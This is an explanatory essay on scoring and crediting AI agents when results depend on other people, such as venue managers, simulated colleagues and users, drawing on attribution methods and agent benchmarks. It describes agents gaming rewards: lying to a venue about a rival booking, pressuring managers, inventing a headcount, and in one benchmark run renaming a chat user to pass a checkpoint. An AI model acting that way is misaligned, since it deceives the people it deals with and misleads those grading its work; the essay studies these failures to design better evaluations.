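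The condition often fails, perhaps most often because the grader misjudges the enquiry. Suppose good and bad enquiries are equally likely, and the grader is right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to how venues respond. An enquiry it grades as good then has an 80% chance of being good, and an offer from the venue raises this to 91%. If the grader is right 99% of the time, an offer raises the chance only from 99% to 99.6%, so the case for counting the venue's answer is strongest where direct grading is poor.

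The grader may also check for the wrong things. If managers care mostly about whether the client can move the date, but the grading criteria cover only headcount, layout and budget, then offers will depend mostly on something the criteria leave out.

Some of the agent's work also doesn't appear in the enquiry. Choosing venues that are likely to be free makes offers more likely, so the grader would have to examine the shortlist too. An enquiry can also look better than it is, because an agent that doesn't know the headcount may invent one, and nobody will find out until the venue and the client compare figures.

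Reading every enquiry costs money. Holmström notes that employers commonly pay for a signal only after a bad outcome, and that the signal remains informative when they do. That practice would work badly here, because the careless run ended well and nobody would have read its enquiry. Checking runs at random, which he also discusses, would catch some runs like it.

Even an informative measure may be no use in a score. *A teaching note on the controllability "Principle" and performance measurement* gives numerical examples of this for intermediate tasks, such as preparing items before final assembly. Similarly, if nobody can find a workshop's venue without the joining details, then once 34 people have arrived, checking that the agent sent the details adds no information. If nobody arrived, the same check would be well worth making. Holmström adds that an informative signal may bring no improvement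 if the contract has to take a simple form, such as a linear formula, and a fixed table of points is a very simple contract.

### Three ways to divide the credit

A client who got a workshop may want to know how much of that result was due to the agent, rather than what the result reveals about the agent's work. This is a question of attribution, which means deciding which party's action brought about a result. Formal methods of attribution give different numbers for the same facts. Suppose an offer needs both an enquiry from the agent and a willing venue, and the outcome is worth 1 if both do their part and 0 otherwise.

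The difference reward for a party is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that party had not acted. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) credits the idea to Wolpert and Tumer (1999). Without either the agent or the venue there would be no offer, so each gets $1 - 0 = 1$, and together they receive 2 for an outcome worth 1.

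Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting. The method adds the parties one at a time, credits each with the value it adds on joining, and averages those credits over every possible order. Here the value appears only once both the agent and the venue have joined, so whichever joins second gets all the credit. Each is second in one of the two orders, so each averages one half. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies Shapley values to training groups of agents.

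Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a party's degree of responsibility as $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the party's own action becomes decisive. In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. The agent and the venue were both decisive without any other changes, so each has responsibility 1.

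Difference rewards and degrees of responsibility come apart if two venues make offers and the client needs only one.

| Situation | Party | Difference reward | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and one venue, both necessary | Agent | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| | Venue | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Agent necessary, either of two venues enough | Agent | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| | Each venue | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

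The methods serve different purposes. The difference reward measures what would have been lost without a party, which a client needs to know when deciding whether to keep an agent. Shapley values divide all of a fixed sum, such as a commission, among the parties. The degree of responsibility measures how close a party was to being decisive, so each of the two venues still gets a half even though neither was needed.

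Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility a party should have expected to bear given its beliefs. Suppose an agent leaves out the headcount when writing to a venue that never quotes without one, and it believes there is a 40% chance that the venue is full. If the venue is full, there are two separate obstacles to an offer, and the omission has responsibility 1/2. If the venue has a room, the omission alone prevents the offer and has responsibility 1. The agent's blame is $0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.8$ whether or not the venue is actually full, so blame is a better guide than responsibility to how well the agent decided.

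A later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), adds that people's judgements about causes depend on what they consider normal. A full venue is more normal than a missing headcount, which may be why most people would cite the missing headcount first as the cause.

Difference rewards also require deciding what would have happened had the agent not acted. If nobody had written to the venue, there would have been no offer, so the agent's credit for an offer is 1. But the client might have sent a two-line email instead, which gets an offer 20% of the time. Compared with that, a good enquiry adds only 0.3 on average. A client comparing an agent with doing the job themselves should use the 0.3 figure.

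Someone also has to find out what would have happened otherwise, which can be straightforward in a simulation. The wildfire benchmark replays one step of the fire without a given agent's suppression and rewards the agent for the difference. Agents trained this way ended with a burn score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for agents that all received the same team reward. The score reflects how long each part of the map burned. The difference reward did better in all eight pairs of runs matched by random seed.

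Results with language models are less clear. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) scores each agent by how the joint outcome changes when that agent is removed and the others stay fixed. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tried a similar reward on a system in which regional agents feed a global agent that writes the report. This reward did slightly worse on clinical measures than giving every agent the same reward. The paper's explanation is that deleting one agent's output leaves the global agent with an unfamiliar kind of input, for which it partly compensates. The measured difference therefore reflects both what the missing agent contributed and how well the global agent compensates.

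A method in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) is closer to what the workshop needs. It creates several worlds that look identical to the agents but differ in hidden facts, then replays the agents' whole policy in each, once with a request for information and once without. Comparing the two replays, and allowing for the burden of the request, gives a value for the decision to ask, which is the part the agent controls.

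All these systems consist of agents that one designer can train or rerun, but nobody is training a venue manager or can rerun her decisions, so the credit she receives has no effect. Cutting the agent's share from 1 to 1/2 doesn't help much either. If offers are its only source of reward, an agent that gets half a point for each still does best by getting as many as possible, and none of the three methods accounts for how it got them.

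### What a reward for "yes" encourages

An agent can make an offer more likely by sending a complete enquiry, but stating a false deadline, inventing a rival or sending a fifth reminder might also help. An agent that earns reward whenever someone agrees has a reason to use any tactic that gets agreement.

Holmström's lecture describes how Wells Fargo gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers. These sales were supposed to depend on customers agreeing, but as the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank made about $2.6 million from the fake accounts but faced $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs or resigned.

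Rewarding offers also makes them worse evidence. The ratio of 2.5 holds for agents that nobody has trained to get offers. If an agent learns to pressure managers and its poor enquiries then get offers half the time, as good ones do, the ratio falls to 1 and an offer no longer distinguishes a good enquiry from a poor one. An evaluator can therefore count offers quite safely as long as no developer uses the scores to train or select the next version.

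An agent may also neglect whatever earns no points. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Their formal model concerns a building contractor who divides his attention between a measurable task, such as finishing on time, and one that can't be measured, such as being courteous or giving helpful advice. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner without the second task. For a fixed wage, the contractor will still do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the homeowner likes. Once he gets a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on the other task costs him money, so he drops it and the job loses all its value. The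 best simple contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

For the workshop agent, getting offers is the measurable task, and being honest and considerate towards the venue is the other. Whether the result carries over depends on what the agent does when it gets no reward either way. The contractor is willing to do some work and doesn't mind doing it properly. A language model has the habits its earlier training gave it. Leaving offers unrewarded preserves those habits if they are good, but a fixed wage won't make a model work harder if it tends to be lazy.

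A designer can respond by measuring the neglected task, weakening the reward for the measured one, or forbidding certain actions. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe constraints as substitutes for incentives and say that firms use constraints widely when performance is hard to assess. A ban on repeating a request after a clear refusal is one such constraint. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For example, one agent could search for venues and be rewarded for its hit rate, while another could write to managers and receive no reward based on their decisions.

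### Removing the reward that runs through a person

The alternatives so far either reward the agent when someone says yes or don't. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a finer rule, which rewards an agent for its effect on the outcome except for the part that occurs through something it shouldn't be manipulating.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" uses the term "delicate state" for a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that deliberate influence can easily harm and for which a good reward is hard to write down. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an agent can have an incentive to control the delicate state only if some path runs from its action through that state to its reward. The paper's method breaks that path and leaves the others in place.

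In simplified notation, let $U(a, Z)$ be the reward from action $a$ when the delicate state is $Z$. An ordinary agent chooses $a$ to maximise $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is the state that its own action produces. A path-specific agent maximises

$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

where $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the state that would have come about under some default action $\bar{a}$. Changing the state then earns nothing, because the calculation ignores the change.

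Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. The path-specific agent computes its reward as if the person were still blocking the short way, so it gains nothing by barging and takes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. The designers never had to decide how bad barging is. That would be easy here, but it would be hard to decide how bad it is to change a person's beliefs.

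They also tested the method on a simulated content recommender. They treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good but shouldn't reshape people's tastes. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no appreciable change in how loyalty developed.

A designer has to make the same choice about the venue manager. Besides the earlier good and poor enquiries, the agent could send a third message, a good enquiry with a false claim that a rival venue is about to sign. Suppose the claim makes some managers drop another customer's provisional booking, so that 60% offer a room and only 30% reply that they are full. The table gives the average reward for each message, with the poor enquiry as the default action.

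| Message | One point for an offer | Path through the manager removed entirely | Only the path through the false belief removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor enquiry | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Good enquiry | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Good enquiry with the false claim | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

An ordinary reward for offers makes lying the agent's best policy. Removing from the reward everything that passes through the manager stops that, but then a good enquiry earns no more than a poor one. If completing the enquiry takes any effort, the agent will learn not to do it. It will also have no reason to answer the manager's questions or suggest a date that suits her better. Not rewarding a yes therefore makes more work for the manager, who has to write back and ask for the headcount.

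Most people would want the result in the last column, where the agent gains by telling the manager what she needs to know but not by deceiving her. To achieve this, a designer has to decide in advance which kinds of influence are legitimate, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is a complicated ethical decision. A false claim is easy to classify, but a true remark that the client may book elsewhere is harder because it both informs the manager and pressures her.

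This is also difficult in practice, because the designer needs a causal diagram and a way to observe beliefs. For effects over more than one time step, experiments alone can't identify the quantities involved, but the designer can compute them in a simulation. With a simulated venue manager, a tester could approximate the last column by deleting the false claim, regenerating the reply, and rewarding the agent for the second reply.

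The method also removes only the incentive to influence someone, so an agent with nothing to gain from misleading a manager can still mislead her by writing badly. In the recommender experiment, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because by assumption users came to like whatever they saw.

A cruder option, which needs no causal diagram, is to give the agent its point for any clear answer, whether an offer or "we're full". With the same numbers, a poor enquiry earns 0.6 and a good one 0.9, so the agent gains as much from writing a good enquiry as it would if only offers counted. Adding the false claim leaves the score at 0.9, because it only turns refusals into offers. The agent would still have a reason to chase silent venues, so it would need a limit on reminders. It could also collect easy points by asking for things that nobody could provide, since a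 venue asked to seat 3,000 people tomorrow will refuse at once. Someone would still have to read the enquiries to catch such requests.

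## Benchmarks that give points stage by stage

Benchmark builders have to decide what each stage is worth before any agent has attempted it. Xu and colleagues did this for all 175 tasks in The Agent Company, their simulated software firm. Twenty students, software engineers and project managers spent more than two months and about 3,000 hours writing the tasks, the checkpoints and the programs that test them.

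An agent in this firm has its own workspace and access to internal websites for code, documents, project planning and chat. It can message its colleagues, who are simulated users, each with a written profile that gives a name, a job and a list of projects. In one task, the agent has to complete part of a US tax form from the company's accounts and ask the finance director, David Wong, about two ambiguous questions. It can earn five points for answering all 16 questions on the form correctly and three for asking the right person.

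There are three kinds of checkpoint. Action checkpoints test whether the agent did something the task required, such as opening a particular page. Data checkpoints test whether its output, such as the answers on the tax form, is correct and complete. Collaboration checkpoints test its dealings with colleagues, such as its question to David Wong. Most of the tests are short programs that inspect files, websites and messages. In 51 of the tasks, a language model also helps judge answers that a program can't easily compare.

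Xu and colleagues wanted the points to reflect how much each checkpoint matters to the task, and someone who hadn't written the task checked that its points were consistent with those of other tasks. But the points also partly reflect difficulty. In the task that involves copying a code repository, building a program and starting a server, the three checkpoints are worth one, three and two points. The build is worth more than the running server, which is what the user asked for, because the agent must change a setting to skip part of the build.

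Importance and difficulty are different reasons for giving a step points, and they can justify different scores when the step depends on other people. In the workshop example, a venue's offer matters a great deal to the client, but how hard it is to get depends mostly on whether the venue is full.

### Half the marks for finishing

Xu and colleagues reserve half the marks for agents that pass every checkpoint:

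$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

In one example, an agent has to move unfinished work to the next planning period, tell the people responsible, measure how much of a program its tests cover, write a report, and revise the report after feedback from a simulated manager. The agent moved the work (2 points out of 2) and told the right people (1 out of 1). It downloaded the program but couldn't run the measurement (1 out of 2), and it earned nothing for the report (0 out of 2) or the revision (0 out of 1). Its total was 4 of the 8 points, which gave it a score of 0.25. The manager never had a report to comment on, so the last zero doesn't measure how well the agent handles feedback.

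Under this rule, the last checkpoint can matter more than all the others together. An agent with 7 points out of 8 scores 0.44, and the eighth point raises its score to 1. This gives a strong incentive to finish, but it is harsh if the last checkpoint depends on someone else. Suppose the workshop agent does everything right and the venue and the client both agree, but 29 people come instead of 30. With one point per step, the agent's score drops from 1 to 0.42.

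The rule also makes the published scores hard to interpret. Without the half reserved for finishing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in the September 2025 version of the paper would be 48.3%. Completed tasks account for 30.3 percentage points, which leaves 18.0 for the 69.7% of tasks the agent didn't complete. On those tasks it earned an average of $18.0/69.7$, or about 26% of the points.

This doesn't mean that the agent usually got a quarter of the way, because some checkpoints are much easier than others. An agent that copies a repository and then gets stuck has done very little of what the user wanted.

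### Colleagues who answer

Xu and colleagues describe two failures that involve the agent's coworkers. In one, the agent asked a coworker called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent never wrote to her and ended the run as if the task were complete.

This was entirely the agent's failure, since Alex had given it everything it needed. But a grader that checked only whether Chen had received a message would get the same result if Alex had never replied. The grader would also have to record Alex's answer to tell the two cases apart.

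In the other case, the agent couldn't find the right person to ask in the chat system, so it gave another user that person's name. A checkpoint that tested only for a message to a user with that name would pass this run. The checkpoint has to identify the person by something the agent can't edit.

It's less clear that colleagues were the main obstacle. Xu et al. take low scores on the 79 tasks that involve the chat system as a sign that agents lack communication skills. But Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 29.1% of those tasks, close to its 30.3% overall, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also completed 29.1%, above its 26.3% overall. Both did far worse on the 70 tasks that involve the company's online office software, where Gemini completed 12.9% and Claude 11.4%. Weaker models such as GPT-4o did have more trouble with the chat tasks than with the rest.

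The colleagues are also unusually easy to deal with. In one task, the agent has to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who is free only on Thursday. It proposes Thursday at 10:30 and both accept. There is a day that suits them both because the designers, like those of other benchmarks, made sure that every task was possible, so no refusal in this firm ever ends the job. (How closely simulated users resemble real people is a separate problem.)

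### When the checks are wrong

The points also depend on the programs that award them. In May 2026, Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-to-run tests, released a partial rebuild of the benchmark by Xu and colleagues. The rebuild's developers found problems with many of the original scorers. One compares text so literally that it fails correct answers over small differences in format. Another, for a task in which the agent marks an exam, checks for results that the instructions didn't call for. A third marks answers about a research paper very strictly. Agents may therefore have lost some points they deserved. The rebuild keeps the original scoring for comparison and offers an improved version for some of these tasks.

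The rebuild also reports pass or fail separately from the share of checkpoints passed. This is clearer than blending them, but it makes the rebuild's scores easy to misread next to the original's. On a task about checking expense claims, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.38 in the original, and one running Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 in the rebuild. The Sonnet agent probably got further, because a score of 0.38 under the original rule means it earned about three quarters of the points.

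Neither run is a good guide to current agents. The original dates from June 2025. The rebuild so far covers about a fifth of the tasks, and the ones it covers need only the file-sharing site. Its developers have left the tasks with simulated colleagues for later.

### Long tasks with many checkpoints

*OSWORLD 2.0*, from June 2026, divides its tasks much more finely, averaging about 27 checkpoints each. It uses final-state scoring, which tests only what is true when the run ends. An agent can reach the checkpoints in any order, but it gets nothing for work it later undoes. Historical scoring, which counts the most progress reached at any moment, would give credit for that work. Most of the tests are programs that inspect files and websites, and a language model's judgement accounts for 11.5% of the total marks.

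Some tasks change while the agent is working. In one, the agent processes purchase orders, and a message in the team chat overrides an earlier rule. A later correction changes the budget and the supplier rules. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file directly and overwrote a row it should have left unchanged.

Nobody can predict when such a message will arrive, but an agent can check for new ones before it submits. Final-state scoring rewards this check, because an order that was right at ten o'clock earns nothing if the rule changed at eleven. It would be unfair to penalize an agent for missing a message that arrived too late to act on. In the workshop example, an agent that sends correct joining details shouldn't lose the mark because the venue moves the event to another room an hour later, unless keeping participants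 up to date was part of its job.

Other tasks lack information that only the user has. In one, the agent must complete an application for a document that exchange visitors to the US need, but some of the financial evidence is missing. Weaker agents submitted the application incomplete instead of asking the simulated user for the evidence. The agent controls whether it asks, so it is reasonable to mark it down for not asking.

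However, only 10 of the benchmark's 108 tasks include changes of this kind, and only 6 require the agent to ask the user something. The overall scores therefore mainly measure performance on long computer tasks that an agent can do by itself.

The completion rate and the partial score can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 when both models could take several actions per turn (49.5% against 48.9%), but it completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). A user who can finish a half-done job themselves might be happy with either model, but one who needs the agent to finish the job would prefer Opus.

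Partial scores and completion rates differ most on the longest tasks, where partial scores stayed high but completion rates fell. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

We would expect some decline even if agents worked just as well on long tasks as on short ones. If an agent passes each checkpoint 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a task with 27 checkpoints 25% of the time and one with 54 checkpoints 6% of the time. But such an agent would have a partial score of 95%, and real agents score far lower. Their mistakes must come in clusters, with some tasks going almost perfectly and others going badly wrong. This fits what *OSWORLD 2.0* reports from individual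 runs. Agents missed new information, submitted work without checking it and forgot instructions, and forgetting a single instruction can make an agent fail several checkpoints.

These results are for models available in June 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best completion rate, 20.6%. A newer model's score is comparable with that only if it comes from the same measure under the same conditions. For example, Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks when it could take only one action per turn. A partial score isn't comparable with the 20.6% because it doesn't measure the completion rate.

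### Credit that depends on earlier steps

Adding up checkpoint scores can give credit to work that rests on a mistake. *INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required an agent to write a four-week recovery plan for a business. One attempt allocated 970 units of stock when only 770 were available. A schedule and a budget based on that figure could be consistent with each other and still be useless.

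Their system generates office tasks for training agents, along with the criteria for marking them. A criterion earns credit only if the criteria it depends on also earned credit. In symbols,

$$\tilde{m}_i = m_i \prod_{j \in D_i} \tilde{m}_j$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the final work satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, $D_i$ is the set of criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\tilde{m}_i$ is the credit it receives. A single failure multiplies everything that depends on it by zero, however far down the chain.

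The overall score averages the criteria within each group and weights the groups. The scoring leaves out any criterion already met at the start, so an agent can't earn marks by doing nothing. Failing an essential criterion reduces the whole group's score to zero.

Hao and colleagues use this score only to diagnose what went wrong. For training, they keep a run only if it passes every required criterion. They trained two models on their own successful runs and then tested them on other benchmarks. On AutomationBench, Qwen3.6-27B's pass rate rose from 14.3% to 18.3% when the judge that chose the runs could open the files and write its own tests. The rate fell slightly, to 13.2%, when the judge could only read a text summary of the work.

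This is good evidence that careful marking improves training, but Hao and colleagues didn't train a model on partly successful runs for comparison, so it doesn't show that all-or-nothing selection is better than partial credit. Their filter would also discard many runs for goals like the workshop. It would reject the careful run because no venue made an offer and the careless run because the enquiry was incomplete, so the model would learn nothing from either.

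A run that passes every criterion may still contain a mistake. In a payroll task, the judge passed a run on all 29 criteria, but a separate check of the files found that the agent had used a tax rate of 19.5% instead of 22%.

### Checklists that allow "can't tell"

A judge may also be unable to tell whether an agent met a criterion. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, a language model writes a checklist for each task from the task's instructions and official test, before seeing any runs. A second model then reads the log of a run and marks each item yes, no or abstain. Only evidence such as file contents and tool output counts, so an agent can't earn a yes by claiming to have done something.

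The score is the number of yeses divided by the number of items the judge could decide. If the judge answers yes to five of eight items, no to one, and can't decide the other two, the score is 5/6. The paper recommends reporting separately that the judge could decide only six of the eight. One version of the score adds a failed item if the official test later fails the run. This lowers a run with nine yeses out of nine from 1.0 to 0.9, so no failed run can get full marks.

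The paper compared the checklist with asking a model for one overall score. When people judged which of two runs at the same task had gone better, the checklist agreed with them 73% of the time and the overall score 61%. The checklist's correlation with people's ratings of overall progress was only 0.38, though people also found progress hard to judge from the logs. They gave runs that passed the official test an average of 8.9 out of 10, and runs that failed it 7.9.

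A checklist can't recover information missing from the log. On a set of software repair tasks, the judge abstained on 42% of items, and it gave the successful and unsuccessful runs the same score in 58 of the 74 pairs it could compare.

Counting every undecided item as a failure would avoid the problem. In the paper's main experiment, it widened the gap between the average scores of runs that passed and runs that failed from 0.34 to 0.45. The paper rejects this option because missing evidence doesn't show that the agent failed. A score may predict the outcome better and still be unfair to an agent whose log is incomplete.

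For the workshop, abstaining helps most with things people do that the judge can't see. If the only record of the careless run is the agent's mailbox, the judge can't tell how many people came. It would mark the shortlist, the offer, the approval and the joining details yes, the enquiry no, and attendance undecided, for a score of 4/5 on the items it decided.

Abstaining doesn't help with the joining details in the careful run. The log clearly shows that the agent never sent them, so the right verdict is no, even though the agent had no venue to send people to. The grader should be able to mark an item as not applicable. Hao and colleagues allow for this by giving each requirement a condition that determines when it applies. A designer could word step E as "if a venue and the client have agreed, the participants have the joining details", and leave the step out of the score when the condition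 isn't met.

### Multiplying the chances of each stage

An older method uses stages to estimate how likely an agent is to complete a task. Phuong and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for tests of dangerous capabilities, where even a small chance of success can matter. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it takes about 1,000 runs on average to see one success. The method instead divides the task into milestones and estimates the chance of reaching each one from the one before:

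$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$$

If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of three milestones, its chance of passing all three is 1 in 1,000, but an evaluator who tests each milestone separately should see a success after about ten runs at each. To test a later milestone, the evaluator starts the agent with the earlier ones already complete, for example by giving it a solution that a person wrote.

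Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as successful only if it reached every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate, and the true success rate fell outside the confidence interval for only one task. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success.

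The formula is biased because it leaves out the successes of agents that skip the milestones. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose steps follow closely from one another, which should have suited the method. They expect the bias to be worse in complicated tasks with many possible routes.

The formula leaves out successes like the careless workshop run. In the earlier figures, half of all enquiries are good, and a good one gets an offer 50% of the time and a poor one 20%, so an agent writing to one venue gets an offer 35% of the time. If "sends a good enquiry" is a milestone, the formula gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$, because it doesn't count offers that follow a poor enquiry.

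Starting an agent partway through is still useful. A tester could give the careful agent an offer and an approved quote and see whether it sends the right joining details. That result would depend only on the agent, whereas the product of all the probabilities also depends on how often venues have rooms free.

### Scoring the two workshop runs

In the careful run, only steps A and B succeeded. In the careless run, every step except B succeeded. The table shows each run's score under six rules, with one point per step.

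| Scoring rule | Careful run | Careless run | What the rule measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 0 | 1 | Whether the client got the workshop |
| All checkpoints passed | 0 | 0 | Whether every step succeeded, whoever decided it |
| Share of steps | 0.33 | 0.83 | How many steps succeeded |
| Rule used by Xu and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.42 | How many steps succeeded, with half the marks kept for a complete run |
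| Prerequisite rule | 0.33 | 0.17 | How many steps succeeded with everything before them also right |
| Controlled steps reached | 1.00 | 0.67 | How well the agent did the steps it had a chance to do |

The careless run scores higher under three rules, the careful run scores higher under two, and they tie under the sixth. The results vary because the rules differ in whether they credit the agent for what the venue, the client and the participants did, and in how heavily they penalize the missing headcount.

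Scoring by share of steps gives a venue's offer the same credit as an email the agent sent. The careless run gains four points from steps C to F and loses only one for its enquiry. To put the careful run ahead, a designer would have to give step B more weight than the four later steps together. The rule used by Xu and colleagues halves the score of any unfinished run, so it can't change the order of two unfinished runs, but it can change the order of two agents over many tasks. An agent that completes half its tasks and earns nothing on the rest scores 0.50 under either rule. One that earns 60% of the points on every task scores 0.60 by share of steps but 0.30 under the rule used by Xu and colleagues.

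The prerequisite rule reverses the ranking because the missing headcount cancels the credit for every later stage. That seems too harsh here, since 34 people did attend the workshop despite the mistake in the enquiry. The rule makes much more sense when a later result depends on an earlier one being correct, as a budget depends on a stock figure, than when it merely came afterwards.

The scores also depend on how the designer draws the dependencies. Suppose we split step B into "each venue has received an enquiry" and "the enquiry is complete", and let the venue's offer depend only on the first. The careless run then earns six of the seven steps, or 0.86, and the careful run earns three, or 0.43. The same rule now favours the careless run, although neither run has changed.

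The last rule leaves out steps C, D and F because other people decide them. It also leaves out step E in the careful run, since the agent never had the details to send. The careful agent did both of the steps it could do, which gives it 1.00, and the careless one did two out of three. This is the best of the six rules for judging the agent's own work, but a client who saw only the 1.00 could not tell that there was no workshop.

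The rule also has weaknesses. A score of two steps out of two is very little evidence, so an evaluator should report how many steps the score covers. An agent that wrote only to venues it knew were full would score well, because it would never reach the later steps. To prevent this, the shortlist checkpoint would have to test whether the venues were likely to be available as well as suitable.

These scores all leave out the step of telling the client about the refusals. If the careful agent stopped without telling anyone, adding that step would cut its score under the last rule from 1.00 to 0.67, the same as the careless agent's score in the table.

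## Experiments that separate the agent's failures from the other party's

To score an agent on the steps it controls, a grader has to know which failures were the agent's. The workshop table makes this clear by listing who decides each step, but responsibility is rarely that clear in real conversations. If a client approves the wrong quote, she may have misread it, or the agent may have put two quotes in one confusing message. Researchers try to separate such causes by changing one party and keeping the other the same.

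Much of this work builds on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. The customer can only talk to the agent. The agent can also look up and change orders or bookings in a database, and it must follow the company's policies. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything the task required.

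### A phone that only the user can touch

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom test in which the customer also has to act. The customer's phone has a fault, and the agent can't touch the phone. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, such as one that turns on roaming for a line. The simulated user has 30 tools for the phone, such as checking the status bar or switching off airplane mode. (The simulated colleagues in The Agent Company, by contrast, mostly just answer messages.)

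The formal model has two players, the agent and the user, who share a single reward. They act one at a time, by using a tool or sending a message. Only the player who makes a tool call sees its result, so the agent can't know that airplane mode is on until the user looks and says so. This is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It is decentralised because the two players decide separately, and partially observable because neither sees the whole state.

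Barres and colleagues built the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, the tool calls that repair it, and a check on the final state. A program confirms that the full set of repairs solves the task and that no smaller subset does. The score depends only on the final checks, such as whether mobile data now works. An agent therefore scores zero if it guides the user through only four of five repairs, or if it gives good instructions that the user ignores.

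GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% in retail and 56% in airline. The tasks also differ between domains, so these figures don't isolate the effect of depending on a user. To measure that effect, Barres and colleagues reran the telecom tasks without a user, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and control of both sets of tools. Success was 18 points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini, which had completed 42% of the tasks with a user.

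Both models are now old, but the comparison is still a good way to break down a failure rate. GPT-4.1 failed 66% of the tasks with a user and about 48% without one, so roughly a quarter of its failures went away when it no longer had to work through someone else. For o4-mini, which failed 58% with a user and about 33% without one, the proportion was over 40%. The gap was smaller on tasks that needed many actions, because agents often failed those even when they controlled every step themselves.

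In a third version, the agent had to work through the user but received the full list of tool calls that would fix the phone. Both models did better than in the ordinary test, and o4-mini gained more, so part of the difficulty is working out the repair during the conversation.

Poor guidance can't be blamed for the whole loss of 18 or 25 points. The written summary gave the agent facts that it would otherwise have had to ask for, and simulated users also make mistakes. Two reviewers read each conversation in a sample and counted the user errors that made success impossible. They found 3 in 50 telecom conversations, 6 in 50 retail conversations and 13 in 100 airline conversations. (The caption gives zero for telecom, but the counts and the text both give three.) At the telecom rate of 6%, user errors could account for at most 6 of the lost points. But 3 in 50 is compatible with a true rate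 of about 1% to 17%, so the users' share of the drop could be a good deal larger.

The same comparison would be harder to interpret for the workshop. A tester could let the agent approve quotes and write in the venue's calendar, then see how many more bookings it made. But a venue manager may not want the booking, so giving the agent her calendar would remove her chance to refuse as well as the need to explain things to her. The phone's owner wants the phone fixed, so giving the agent her tools removes only the need to explain.

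### Real people in place of simulated users

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested whether simulated customers are a fair substitute for people. They used τ-bench's retail tasks and the same GPT-4o agent throughout.

They first changed only the model that played the customer. Over three runs of all 115 tasks, the agent's average success rate was 67.0% when the customer was Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking fell in between. Three runs each are too few to measure the 9-point gap precisely, but it is probably too large to be chance. The newer model may simply be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the benchmark in training. Either way, a developer who tested two agents with different simulated customers could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the agents.

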